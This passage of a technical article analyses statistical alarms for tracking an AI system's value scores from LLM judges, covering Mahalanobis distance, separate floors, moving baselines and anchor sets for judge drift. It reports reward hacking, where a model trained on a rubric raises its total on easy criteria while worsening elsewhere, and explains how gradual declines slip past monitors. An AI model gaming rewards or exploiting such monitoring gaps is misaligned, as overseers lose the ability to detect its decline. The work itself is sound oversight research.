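The nine largest directions contained about 70% of the variance, and the detector did marginally better without them. They were far more useful for telling the classes apart. A simple classifier was right 94.1% of the time using only those nine directions, the same as with all 512, but 20.5% of the time using only the others. Unfamiliar images evidently differed from familiar ones in directions along which familiar images vary little.

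This is good evidence for discounting common variation when the aim is to find something unusual. But discounting it makes a uniform decline in correlated scores harder to detect, because the decline lies almost entirely in the direction with the largest variance. A detector that ignored that direction altogether, as the best one in the table did, would completely miss an equal decline in the running example.

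Later work suggests the pattern depends on the model. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated this kind of test on newer image models, adding directions one at a time, starting from the largest or from the smallest. One model did best using mainly the smallest directions. Some needed only a few of the largest, and others needed nearly all the directions.

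Researchers have also debated whether the length of the feature vector should count. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) divided each vector by its length before computing the distance, keeping only its direction. They tested 44 models on five collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar ones. On average, the share of unfamiliar images missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved.

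The method went wrong because the vectors' lengths varied much more than a normal distribution with one shared covariance matrix would allow. In the affected models, images with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Very plain images, such as a single block of colour, tend to have short vectors, so detectors often missed them.

Janiak and colleagues found that removing a vector's length completely is rarely best. They divided each vector by its length raised to a power, where 0 leaves the vector unchanged and 1 removes the length. On average over 12 models, the detector missed 37.2% of unfamiliar images with a power of 0, 36.0% with a power of 1 and 35.3% with a power chosen for each model. For one model, removing the length raised the share missed from 35.7% to 38.7%. For some models, the best power was negative, which exaggerates differences in length. *MahaVar*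 (2026) adds a term for how much an image's distances to the classes vary, and still gets its best average results when it also removes the length.

An alarm for value scores that copied the best image detector and divided each profile by its length would completely miss a proportional decline, as cosine similarity does.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

The calculations for the running example assume that the operator knows the covariance matrix. In practice, the operator has to estimate it from past profiles, which for five scores means estimating 15 separate variances and covariances. The estimate is least reliable in the directions with very little variance, and errors there matter most because the formula divides by that variance.

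If the true correlation between two scores is 0.943, a modest sample might give an estimate of 0.92 or 0.96. When one score rises by one standard deviation and the other falls by one, *M*² is 25 with the lower estimate and 50 with the higher. When both fall by one standard deviation, *M*² is 1.04 and 1.02 respectively. A small error in the estimated correlation can therefore double the large *M*² for a divergence, but it barely changes the small *M*² for a shared decline.

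Estimation errors also inflate distances in general. In Bubeliny's simulations with two scores correlated at 0.9, the average estimate for a shift with a true squared distance of 5.26 was between 9.1 and 10.2 with five observations in each group, and about 5.9 with twenty.

Hotelling's test corrects for this by raising the limit. For one new profile with five normally distributed scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is about 12.2 if the operator has 100 baseline profiles, 19.3 with 20 and 50 with 10. With only 20 baseline profiles, the textbook limit of 11.07 would produce false alarms about 20% of the time. Raising the limit brings the false-alarm rate back to 5% but makes a uniform decline even harder to detect.

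If one score is an exact combination of others, the matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) does with image features. In the running example at a correlation of 0.9, adding 0.025 to each variance would reduce the squared distance from 103 to 52 for the single collapse, but only from 2.78 to 2.72 for the equal decline. Adding the constant makes the alarm less erratic, but no better at detecting a uniform decline.

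Tonini, Vandin and colleagues remove variables instead in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024). They monitored a machine that makes tissue paper, using 119 measurements taken every second, many of them near-duplicates. Their method repeatedly discards the variable that the others predict best, and stops when the others explain less than 80% of the variance of each remaining variable.

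Discarding redundant measurements is sensible for sensors, but it could hide a serious failure when the measurements are value scores. With correlations of 0.9, the procedure would discard four of the five scores in the running example, because even the last two predict 81% of each other's variance. If only autonomy remained, honesty could collapse without affecting the distance.

The measurements from the paper machine were also far from normally distributed, so Tonini and colleagues could not take the limit from the chi-square distribution. One of their alternatives is to set the limit at the largest distance in the baseline data. Value scores on a scale from 1 to 5 often cluster near the top, so an operator may need to set the limit in a similar way.

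Using past data as the baseline assumes that the past was normal. Tonini and colleagues state this assumption, and experts at the company had checked their baseline data for anomalies. They also prove that as the main directions come to account for all of the normal variation, the distance comes to depend only on the remaining directions. On a factory floor this is an advantage, because changes in temperature and humidity affect many sensors at once and should not set off an alarm. For an AI system, the shared changes in the baseline may include earlier periods of real decline.

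Suppose the five scores in the running example normally vary independently, but a faulty update lowered them all by 0.8 during a fifth of the baseline period. This adds about 0.10 to every variance and covariance, so the scores appear to correlate at 0.29, and it lowers the baseline averages by 0.16. If the same fault returns, its squared distance is 2.7, instead of the 12.8 that would have set off the alarm with a clean baseline.

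The operator can reduce this effect by estimating the covariance matrix from the differences between consecutive profiles and halving the result, because each difference contains the noise of two profiles. If the fault lasted for 10 consecutive profiles out of 50, it affects only two of the 49 differences, one when it began and one when it ended. It then adds about 0.013 to each variance and covariance instead of 0.10. This estimate also leaves out harmless slow swings, such as a seasonal change in the difficulty of requests, so the alarm will fire more often on them.

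## Separate thresholds miss many small declines

Separate thresholds don't need a covariance matrix. The operator sets a limit for each value, and the alarm fires when any score drops below its limit. This catches a collapse on one value and immediately shows which value it was. But a small decline on every value can go undetected because each score may stay above its limit.

### Fixed floors and statistical limits

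A *fixed floor* is the lowest score the operator will accept, regardless of the system's past scores. A *statistical limit* lies some number of standard deviations below the baseline, so it depends on how the system normally behaves. Manufacturers make the same distinction. *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), part of the manual for the statistics program JMP, contrasts control limits, which come from a process's own data, with specification limits, which come from the customer or the design.

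The next table applies both kinds to the equal decline in the running example, with a floor of 2.5 for every value.

| Value | Baseline | Limit three standard deviations below | Floor | After the equal decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Care | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Privacy | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Autonomy | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

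Every score has fallen by 1.6 standard deviations but still passes both tests. The proportional decline passes them too. The single collapse lowers honesty to 2.2 and fails both.

The table shows average scores, and individual profiles vary around them. After the equal decline, autonomy averages only 0.1 above the floor of 2.5, so it often falls below by chance. With independent noise, at least one score would be below the floor in about 69% of these profiles. The same would happen in 5.5% of profiles from an unchanged system, mostly because autonomy's baseline is already close to the floor.

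More data makes the statistical limits more likely to detect the equal decline and the floor less likely to detect it. If the operator averages 16 profiles, the standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.125, and the statistical limits tighten to 0.375 below the baseline. The decline is then almost certain to cross them. The floor stays at 2.5, and the chance that any score falls below it drops from 69% to about 22%. With enough data, the floor will almost never detect this decline, because no value's true average is below 2.5.

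### Why limits loosen as values are added

Each additional statistical limit is another opportunity for a false alarm. A normally distributed score falls more than three standard deviations below its mean 0.135% of the time, half the usual 0.27%, because only falls count here. With five independent scores, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁵ ≈ 0.67%

With 20 scores, the overall rate is 2.7%, or about one check in 37. To keep it at 0.67%, the operator has to set each limit further below the baseline.

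The standard way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of limits. With 20 limits, each gets a rate of 0.034% and sits 3.4 standard deviations below the baseline. A score that used to trigger the alarm by falling 1.5 points now has to fall 1.7.

The correction works whatever the correlations, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But when scores rise and fall together, their false alarms tend to coincide, and the correction is stricter than it needs to be. Serel, Moskowitz and Tang (2000), in *Univariate X̄ control charts for individual characteristics in a multinormal model*, describe Hayter and Tsui's alternative, which uses the correlations to set limits that give exactly the desired overall false alarm rate. If the five scores in the running example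 correlate at 0.9, limits at three standard deviations give an overall rate of 0.34%. The operator could move the limits to 2.77 standard deviations and still have a rate of 0.67%, but would have to estimate the correlations first.

An operator doesn't have to divide the false alarms equally among the limits. Serel and colleagues show that equal shares generally don't minimize cost when false alarms and repairs cost more for some variables than for others. An operator who cares most about honesty could give it half of the 0.67% and divide the rest equally among the other four values. The limit for honesty would then be 2.71 standard deviations below its baseline, and the other limits would be 3.14 below theirs. This raises the chance of detecting a 1.789-point collapse in honesty from 72% to 81%, but lowers the chance of detecting a collapse of the same size in care to about 67%.

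### The cost of looking at one score at a time

The comparison below is between separate limits on five independent scores and an alarm on their average. Both alarms trigger only on falls, and each has an overall false-alarm rate of 0.67%.

Each score's limit is three standard deviations below its baseline. After the equal decline, each score is on average 1.4 standard deviations above its limit, so it has an 8.1% chance of falling below it. The chance that at least one of the five scores falls below its limit is 1 − 0.919⁵, or 34%. In the single collapse, honesty falls by 3.58 standard deviations, which puts it on average 0.58 below its limit. It triggers the alarm 72% of the time, and the other four scores add almost nothing to that chance.

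The average of five independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or 0.224. An alarm on this average has a false-alarm rate of 0.67% if its limit is 2.47 standard deviations below the baseline. The equal decline lowers the average by 0.8, or 3.58 standard deviations, and the single collapse lowers it by 0.358, or 1.6 standard deviations, so the alarm detects the decline 87% of the time and the collapse 19% of the time.

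| Alarm | Equal decline | Single collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 87% | 19% |
| Euclidean distance | 54% | 54% |
| Separate limits | 34% | 72% |

Averaging combines the weak evidence from all five scores, while separate limits detect a decline only if at least one score falls far enough on its own. The average's advantage grows as more values are scored. With 20 independent scores and Bonferroni limits, separate limits detect a fall of 0.8 in every score about 52% of the time, while the average detects it practically every time.

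### Correlation removes the advantage of averaging

Averaging does not cancel noise that all the scores share. The standard deviation of the average therefore grows from 0.224 when the scores are independent to 0.5 when their correlation is 1, where the average is no more informative to the operator than any single score.

The next table gives the power to detect the equal decline at several correlations. The separate limits use the exact correction, so all the alarms keep a false-alarm rate of 0.67%.

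| Correlation | Average score | Separate limits | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 34% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | undefined |

At a correlation of 0.9, separate limits detect the equal decline almost as often as the average does, and they detect the single collapse 79% of the time, compared with 4% for the average. They also detect the equal decline more often than Mahalanobis distance does at every correlation in the table except zero, partly because they test only for falls and partly because Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to shared movement.

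All of these alarms are poor at detecting the equal decline when the scores nearly coincide. As with Mahalanobis distance, the remedy is to rate more outputs rather than add values. If the operator averages four profiles with independent noise, power rises to 81% for the average score and 79% for separate limits.

### Many weak effects and few strong ones

Statisticians have studied the same choice in problems with thousands of measurements, such as testing whether any genes are linked to a disease. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two standard tests. One sums the squared deviations, as Euclidean distance does. The other, the Max test, uses only the largest deviation, which amounts to setting a separate limit for each measurement with a Bonferroni-type correction.

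Which test is better depends on how many of the *p* measurements have really shifted. The sum of squares is essentially optimal when at least about √*p* have shifted, and the Max test is essentially optimal when no more than about *p*^(1/4) have. For 10,000 measurements, those thresholds are roughly 100 and 10. If only one of the 10,000 has shifted, the shift must be on the order of *p*^(1/4), or 10, standard deviations for the sum of squares to detect it reliably, but only about √(2 log *p*), or 4.3, for the Max test.

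These results describe what happens as *p* becomes very large, so they don't establish which alarm an operator should use for five values. The running example still shows the same trade-off on a small scale, as well as the benefit of knowing the direction of change. Both tests Arias-Castro and colleagues compared treat rises and falls alike, which a geneticist might want, but an operator looking for a general decline does better with the average.

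Between the two extremes, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a method called higher criticism. The statistician John Tukey mentioned the idea in class notes in 1976, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it into a test for a small fraction of real effects among many measurements. The test counts the deviations above a threshold, compares the count with the number expected by chance, and repeats this over a range of thresholds to find the most surprising count.

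For five scores, a simplified version with one threshold raises an alarm when at least three scores are more than 1.33 standard deviations below their baselines. With independent scores, this happens by chance 0.67% of the time, the same rate as before. The rule detects the equal decline 69% of the time, twice as often as separate limits. It detects the single collapse only about 4% of the time, because two other scores would also have to be low by chance.

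Another approach is to run a sum-type test and a max-type test together. *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) recommends this when the number of shifted measurements is unknown. The two statistics become independent as the number of measurements grows, so their results are easy to combine without miscounting false alarms. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) extends this independence result to some kinds of correlated measurements, and its combined test does well both when many measurements shift slightly and when a few shift a lot.

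*Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) proves that running both tests, each at half the false-alarm rate, is at least as powerful as running either one alone at that halved rate. But an operator who already knew which kind of change to expect might do better by using the whole false-alarm rate on the right test. With five strongly correlated scores, the two statistics are also far from independent, although halving the rate still controls false alarms.

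### Evidence from factories and hospitals

In quality control, a set of separate limits is usually called simultaneous univariate charts. Engineers have long known that the performance of these charts depends on which variables shift. Runger and Montgomery (1997), in *Multivariate and Univariate Process-Control*, call them very sensitive to the direction of a shift. The running example shows the same pattern.

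In 1990, Pignatiello and Runger proposed charts without this weakness, based on cumulative sums (CUSUMs), which add up deviations over successive checks so that small shifts eventually become visible. One of their charts adds up the deviations of all the variables since the last reset and then takes the Mahalanobis distance of the total. According to *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2007), how quickly this chart detects a shift depends only on the shift's Mahalanobis distance. It therefore detects a joint shift in several variables as quickly as an equally distant shift in one, unlike a set of single-variable charts. But when ratings are positively correlated, a uniform decline has a small Mahalanobis distance, so this chart would also be slow to detect it.

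The order of the steps matters. Bersimis and colleagues report that Pignatiello and Runger, and separately Crosier, got poor results when they computed a distance at each check and then accumulated the distances. A likely reason is that a distance has no sign, so random rises and falls can't cancel. An operator who stores only a daily distance from the baseline loses the direction of each change, which a better alarm would need.

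Fricker (2007), in *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance*, compared separate and joint charts that detect changes in only one direction. Health departments use such charts to look for outbreaks in counts of patients' complaints, so they want to detect rises. Fricker simulated six data streams and set every method to give a false alarm once in 100 checks on average. The joint CUSUM generally detected shifts faster than six separate CUSUMs, especially small shifts, although the separate charts were slightly faster for some larger ones.

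Separate limits sometimes did better than a joint method. In Fricker's comparison of charts that use only the latest observation, six separate limits beat a one-directional version of Hotelling's chart when the streams correlated at 0.3, no matter how many streams had shifted. This agrees with the table above, where separate limits overtake Mahalanobis distance once the scores are moderately correlated.

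Fricker also used two and a half years of respiratory complaints from five hospitals, whose counts had correlations between 0 and 0.49. The separate charts tended to detect an artificial outbreak slightly faster when it affected one hospital, and the joint chart tended to be slightly faster when it affected three or all five. Without an artificial outbreak, the two methods mostly gave alarms within about a day of each other. But on 25 February 2003, near the peak of a mild flu season, only the joint chart gave an alarm. One hospital's count had visibly risen and two others may have risen slightly, and Fricker suggests that the combination was enough to trigger it. Fricker recommends running both methods and treating a separate alarm as a possible local event and a joint alarm as a possible regional one.

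The evidence from monitoring individual patients is more mixed. In *Predicting deterioration in general ward using early deterioration indicator*, Ghosh, Yang and colleagues (2016) say that alarms on a single vital sign can miss deteriorating patients and raise many false alarms, and that scores combining several signs perform better. But in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) found that single-sign triggers at their hospital outperformed the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for each vital sign and triggers a call to the rapid response team at seven points. They attribute this partly to a lower activation threshold. An alarm that triggers more easily will usually catch more cases, so their result doesn't show that looking at signs separately is better at the same false-alarm rate.

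### What floors do well

Bersimis and colleagues report that J. Edward Jackson, a specialist in multivariate quality control, required any such procedure to identify the problem as well as detect it. Serel and colleagues point out that Hotelling's chart is bad at identifying the problem. With separate thresholds, if honesty falls below its floor, the operator knows where to start looking.

A floor also needs no history. An operator only has to decide what score is acceptable and can use the floor from the first day, whereas even statistical limits require a baseline and a standard deviation for each value. The decision may be hard to justify, and a judge's 2.5 for privacy may not be as bad as its 2.5 for honesty.

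The strongest reason to use floors is that they prevent high scores on some values from offsetting a serious failure on another. SAFi's hard limits on non-negotiable values serve this purpose, and researchers who train language models have adopted similar rules. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge scores a model's answers on several criteria, and training rewards high totals. The model can then learn to raise its total by scoring well on easy criteria.

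*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric with about 90% of its weight on the presence of particular content and less than 9% on penalties for errors and other faults. Three judges who did not use the rubric rated answers from before and after training. All three gave the trained model higher marks for completeness and lower marks on every other dimension, including overall quality.

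*CARE* (2026) prevents this kind of trade with a veto. It multiplies the total reward by a 0 or 1 for each hard constraint, so breaking any of them reduces the reward to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives each dimension a "failure clause". A response that triggers the clause, for example by delaying urgent care, gets no credit for that dimension. The dimension scores are still added together, so a high score on one can make up for a failure on another.

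A veto catches serious failures, but a model that became slightly worse on every criterion could avoid triggering it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. The second condition counts partial failures across criteria, much as the three-score rule counts moderate falls, so two partial failures can trigger it even though either alone would not.

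## Moving baselines and changing judges

The calculations so far assume a fixed baseline and a judge with constant standards. If the baseline is continually updated, it can fall along with the scores, so the gap never grows large enough to set off an alarm. If the judge becomes harsher, every score can drop even though the system hasn't changed. Changing the metric fixes neither problem.

### A baseline that follows the scores down

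Some monitors, including SAFi, compare each new output with an exponential moving average of earlier ones. After each output, the average keeps a share of its old value, called the memory weight, which is 0.9 by default in SAFi.

Let *m* be the running average before an output arrives, *x* the output's score on one value, and *G* the gap *m* − *x*. The average then becomes 0.9*m* + 0.1*x*. If the next score is 0.02 lower, the new gap is

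(0.9*m* + 0.1*x*) − (*x* − 0.02) = 0.9*G* + 0.02

The gap stops growing at 0.2, because 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. In general, if scores fall by *g* per output and the memory weight is *w*, the gap settles at *g*/(1 − *w*).

The next table applies this to all five scores in the running example, leaving out random variation.

| Outputs since the decline began | Total fall per score | Gap from running average | Euclidean distance from running average | Euclidean distance from original baseline |
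|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4.47 |

After 100 outputs, autonomy has dropped from 3.4 to 1.4, but the distance from the running average is still 0.45, less than the 1.12 that ordinary variation typically produces. Separate thresholds for each score also miss the decline, because each score is only 0.2 below its own running average. If the decline then stops, this gap shrinks by a tenth with every output. After 22 outputs it is below 0.02, and the monitor treats the degraded system as normal.

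Comparing two moving windows, as Target's monitor does, has the same limitation. The middles of its 7-day and 30-day windows are 11.5 days apart, so a steady fall of 0.02 points a day produces a gap of 0.23 that never grows.

### False alarms from a frozen baseline

The alternative is to estimate the baseline once and keep it fixed. *Who Drifted* does this for every combination of value and topic, and tests whether the average has fallen more than 0.05 below its original level on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin allows for error in the original estimate. Because the baseline doesn't move, small losses can add up until they exceed the margin, however slowly they occur.

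However, a frozen baseline also makes legitimate changes look like declines. Suppose the operator opens the system to new users with harder requests, and every score falls by 0.3 even though the system answers any given request as well as before. An alarm on the average of five independent scores, with a false-alarm rate of 0.67% per check, would fire on about 13% of checks until somebody reset the baseline. A running-average baseline with a memory weight of 0.9 would absorb 90% of the change within 22 outputs.

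A longer memory would reveal more of the gradual decline but make the average slower to adjust to the legitimate change. With a weight of 0.99, the gap after 40 outputs of the gradual decline would be 0.66, most of the true fall of 0.8, but the average would need about 230 outputs to absorb nine-tenths of the legitimate change.

Comparing each release with the one before it also moves the baseline, in larger steps. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI marks results that differ significantly from those of the previous production model, GPT-5.3 Instant. If four releases in a row each lowered every score by 0.2, each drop might be too small to count as significant, but the total drop would be 0.8. OpenAI also lists results for earlier models, so readers can look for a cumulative decline themselves.

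The same document merges the "harassment" and "hate" categories into a single evaluation. After a change like this, an operator has to recompute any frozen baseline under the new definition.

A sensible policy is to replace a frozen baseline only when someone has explained why the scores moved, and to record how much each replacement changes the baseline. If four replacements each lower the baseline by 0.2, the record still shows a total fall of 0.8.

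### A harsher judge looks like a worse system

Severity is a judge's general tendency to score low or high. If a judge starts scoring every output 0.8 lower on every value, the baseline profile in the running example becomes the same as the equal-decline profile. Any distance, average or threshold computed from the scores then gives the same result whether the judge became harsher or the system got worse. A judge can also become 0.8 more lenient while the system gets 0.8 worse, which leaves the profile unchanged.

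Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. A small change in the judge's instructions can cause it. *Who Drifted* had the same model score the same texts again with a stricter prompt that told it, for example, to "reserve 4 for flawless work". For summaries of online posts, all four scores fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale. An equal decline in all four scores accounts for 91% of the squared length of that change. For assistants' replies, four of the five scores fell and verbosity rose slightly.

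Sunkavalli's larger audit measured the severity of 12 model judges from four providers on 2,377 student essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. On 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below, a span of 219 points. On the 1,400 English essays, the span was 15–33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

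The judges' correlations with the human scores on the Portuguese essays were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Pearson correlation doesn't measure whether a judge scores high or low overall, so two judges can look equally good by this measure and still differ by 219 points on the average essay. Repeating the request makes a judge's score steadier but doesn't remove its severity, so the score is no closer to what a person would give.

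The audit also included five pairs of older and newer judges, and severity shifted in all five by more than chance would explain. The next table shows each judge's average difference from the human scores and the change in weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Old and new judge | Old difference | New difference | Shift | Change in kappa (90% interval) |
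|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

(Some shifts differ by a point from the rounded figures beside them.)

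Kappa clearly moved in four of the five pairs, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity shifts while agreement with people stays the same. The table suggests that kappa depends on how far the judge's average is from the human average, since it rose when the new judge's average was closer and fell when it was further away. Llama went from 30 points above the human average to 40 points below it, so its distance from that average hardly changed, and neither did its kappa. The Pearson correlations moved by no more than about 0.03 in any pair. An operator who tracks kappa would therefore often notice a new judge, but wouldn't learn how far the scores had moved or in which direction.

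In another null result, correcting for severity swapped some neighbouring judges in the ranking by kappa, but no swap was larger than chance could produce. The test could only have detected swaps of more than about 0.11 in kappa, so smaller effects remain possible. Severity matters a great deal when comparing this month's scores with last month's, though it may matter little when choosing the best judge from a list.

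Operators also can't assume that a newer judge is harsher or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5. Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy of neighbouring models in two families. After correction for multiple tests, only 2 of 18 comparisons showed a significant change, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

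### Why ignoring level is the wrong remedy

If judges differ this much in severity, the operator could remove most false alarms from harsher judges by subtracting each profile's average, or by using Pearson correlation or cosine similarity. Doing so assumes that the level of a score reflects the judge more than the output.

So would most alarms for real uniform declines, because these measures discount a change in level whatever its cause.

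The observed change in a score is the change in the system plus the change in the judge. One observation can't determine both, so the operator needs another measurement that depends on the judge alone.

### Rescoring an anchor set

An *anchor set* provides that measurement. It consists of fixed outputs that the current judge scores again on a schedule. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, save a set of outputs and have the judge score each one on every value.
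2. On a schedule, and whenever the judge may have changed, have the current judge score the same outputs with the same rubric.
3. For each value, subtract each anchor's old score from its new score and average the differences. The result is the estimated shift in the judge.
4. Subtract this shift from the change in the system's scores.

The next table shows how this works when each change applies equally to all five values.

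| What happened | Change in new outputs | Change in anchors | Estimated change in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge became harsher | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Only the system got worse | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Both happened | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| A lenient judge hid a decline | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The first three cases have the same Euclidean distance from the baseline, 1.789, and the last has a distance of zero. After the subtraction, the operator can apply any of the metrics to the corrected profile.

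The operator has to save the outputs, not just the prompts. If the system answered the prompts again, a decline in the system would also lower the anchors' scores, and the subtraction would cancel out the decline. The anchors should go through the same software as everything else. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software recorded a verdict for answer A whenever it couldn't parse a judge's first reply, so a change in formatting alone could have altered the results.

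Estimating a shift doesn't require human ratings of the anchors. *Who Drifted* tracks the gap between the judge's scores and fixed human ratings, but subtracting one gap from another cancels the human ratings. Human ratings are useful for checking whether the judge's scores were right, which matters if the operator relies on a fixed floor.

Even an unchanged judge doesn't always give the anchors the same scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two models to choose between the same pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the choices differed from the model's own majority verdict. Averaging over many anchors reduces this noise. If the differences between old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 20 anchors has a standard error of 0.5/√20, or about 0.11 points. Scoring more outputs from the system doesn't reduce this error, because the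 same estimated shift is subtracted from all of them.

Sunkavalli tested the method on the essays in an analysis added after the pre-registration. Old and new judges scored each of the same 20 essays three times, and a paired significance test compared the results. The test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the fifth, the 19-point shift in Claude Opus, required about 100 essays.

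Sunkavalli also simulated the switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 for a group of essays that hadn't changed. Without a correction, the group's average appeared to fall by 133 points. After Sunkavalli adjusted each version to match human scores on 100 anchor essays, the false change averaged −0.1 points over many random choices of anchors. For any one choice, the error was within about 13 points, a tenth of the original error, 95% of the time.

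The correction works much less well for individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human scoring but failed under the original Nova Lite. Adjusting its average with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. An operator who applies a floor to individual outputs will therefore still make many mistakes after removing the judge's average severity.

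One of the audit's judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study. An operator who waits for a new version before scoring the anchors may find that the old judge is gone and have no anchor scores from it to compare with.

### When an anchor set fails

Sunkavalli drew the anchors at random from the same collection as the essays being corrected, which is the most favourable case. If the anchors differ from the system's current outputs, the judge's shift on the anchors may not apply to those outputs.

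Zhang and Yang found this problem with 348 proposals for machine-learning research. Their 48 anchors included proposals chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 scored the anchors 0.30 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, but it scored 220 other proposals only 0.11 lower, a difference that could have been chance. Subtracting the anchors' shift would have made an unchanged system appear to improve. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the error went the other way, because the newer judge was harsher by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the larger set. (The anchors may also vary more in quality, which would make the same shift look smaller in standard deviations.)

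The average shift can also hide opposite shifts for good and bad outputs. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. This is a particular problem when a system is getting worse, because its outputs move into a part of the quality range where the judge's shift is different. The operator can estimate separate shifts for weak, middling and strong anchors, but needs enough anchors of each kind.

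Anchors near the ends of the scale are not very informative. On a scale that starts at 1, an anchor that scored 1.2 under the old judge can lose only 0.2 points, even if the new judge marks most outputs 0.8 lower. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem when judges compare many models with one reference model. The best and worst models made poor references because nearly all their comparisons came out the same way.

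Subtraction can't help when the new judge barely distinguishes between outputs. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one and its lists of defects separated the sound proposals from the flawed ones. With such a judge, a real decline could leave every value score unchanged. The same model scored code reviews without this problem, so the operator has to test the judge on the kind of output it will score.

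Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking a new judge in a fixed order, which takes about 200 calls. The operator shouldn't use the judge if more than half of its scores are identical or if it no longer separates good anchors from bad ones. If it ranks the anchors differently by more than ordinary noise would explain, the operator should rescore the old outputs with the new judge. Subtracting a shift is reasonable only if the ranking holds up. Zhang and Yang chose the exact limits after seeing some of their data, although the limits also gave sensible results on two later pairs of judges.

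An anchor set can also be too small, or the judge can rescore it too rarely. The monitor in *Who Drifted* has one alarm for the system's scores and another for the anchors' scores. If the system alarm fires first, the monitor waits for a set number of more outputs before attributing the drift to the system, in case the anchor alarm fires too. In one simulation, the judge became harsher and the system didn't change. The monitor wrongly attributed the drift to the system in 48 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 outputs, but in no runs with 200 anchors and one rescored for every 5 outputs.

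Subtler changes also need the larger set. When *Who Drifted* replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the smaller anchor set detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on assistants' replies, and the larger set detected it in all 60. On summaries, even the larger set missed it in 10 of 60 runs.

When both alarms fire within the waiting period, the monitor in *Who Drifted* reports only that the judge has changed, even if the system has also declined. The operator has to estimate the judge's shift and check whether any decline remains after accounting for it. The anchor alarm also combines all topics, so it has less power to detect a judge that has become harsher on only one topic, such as code.

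Finally, anchors go out of date. Users may start asking for things that no anchor covers, or the operator may change what counts as a good answer, so that the old human ratings no longer apply. Fresh human ratings can catch this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors the judges that check its explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 new explanations, with extra weight on recently added titles. An alert goes off if a judge agrees with the majority verdict much less than the individual raters do.

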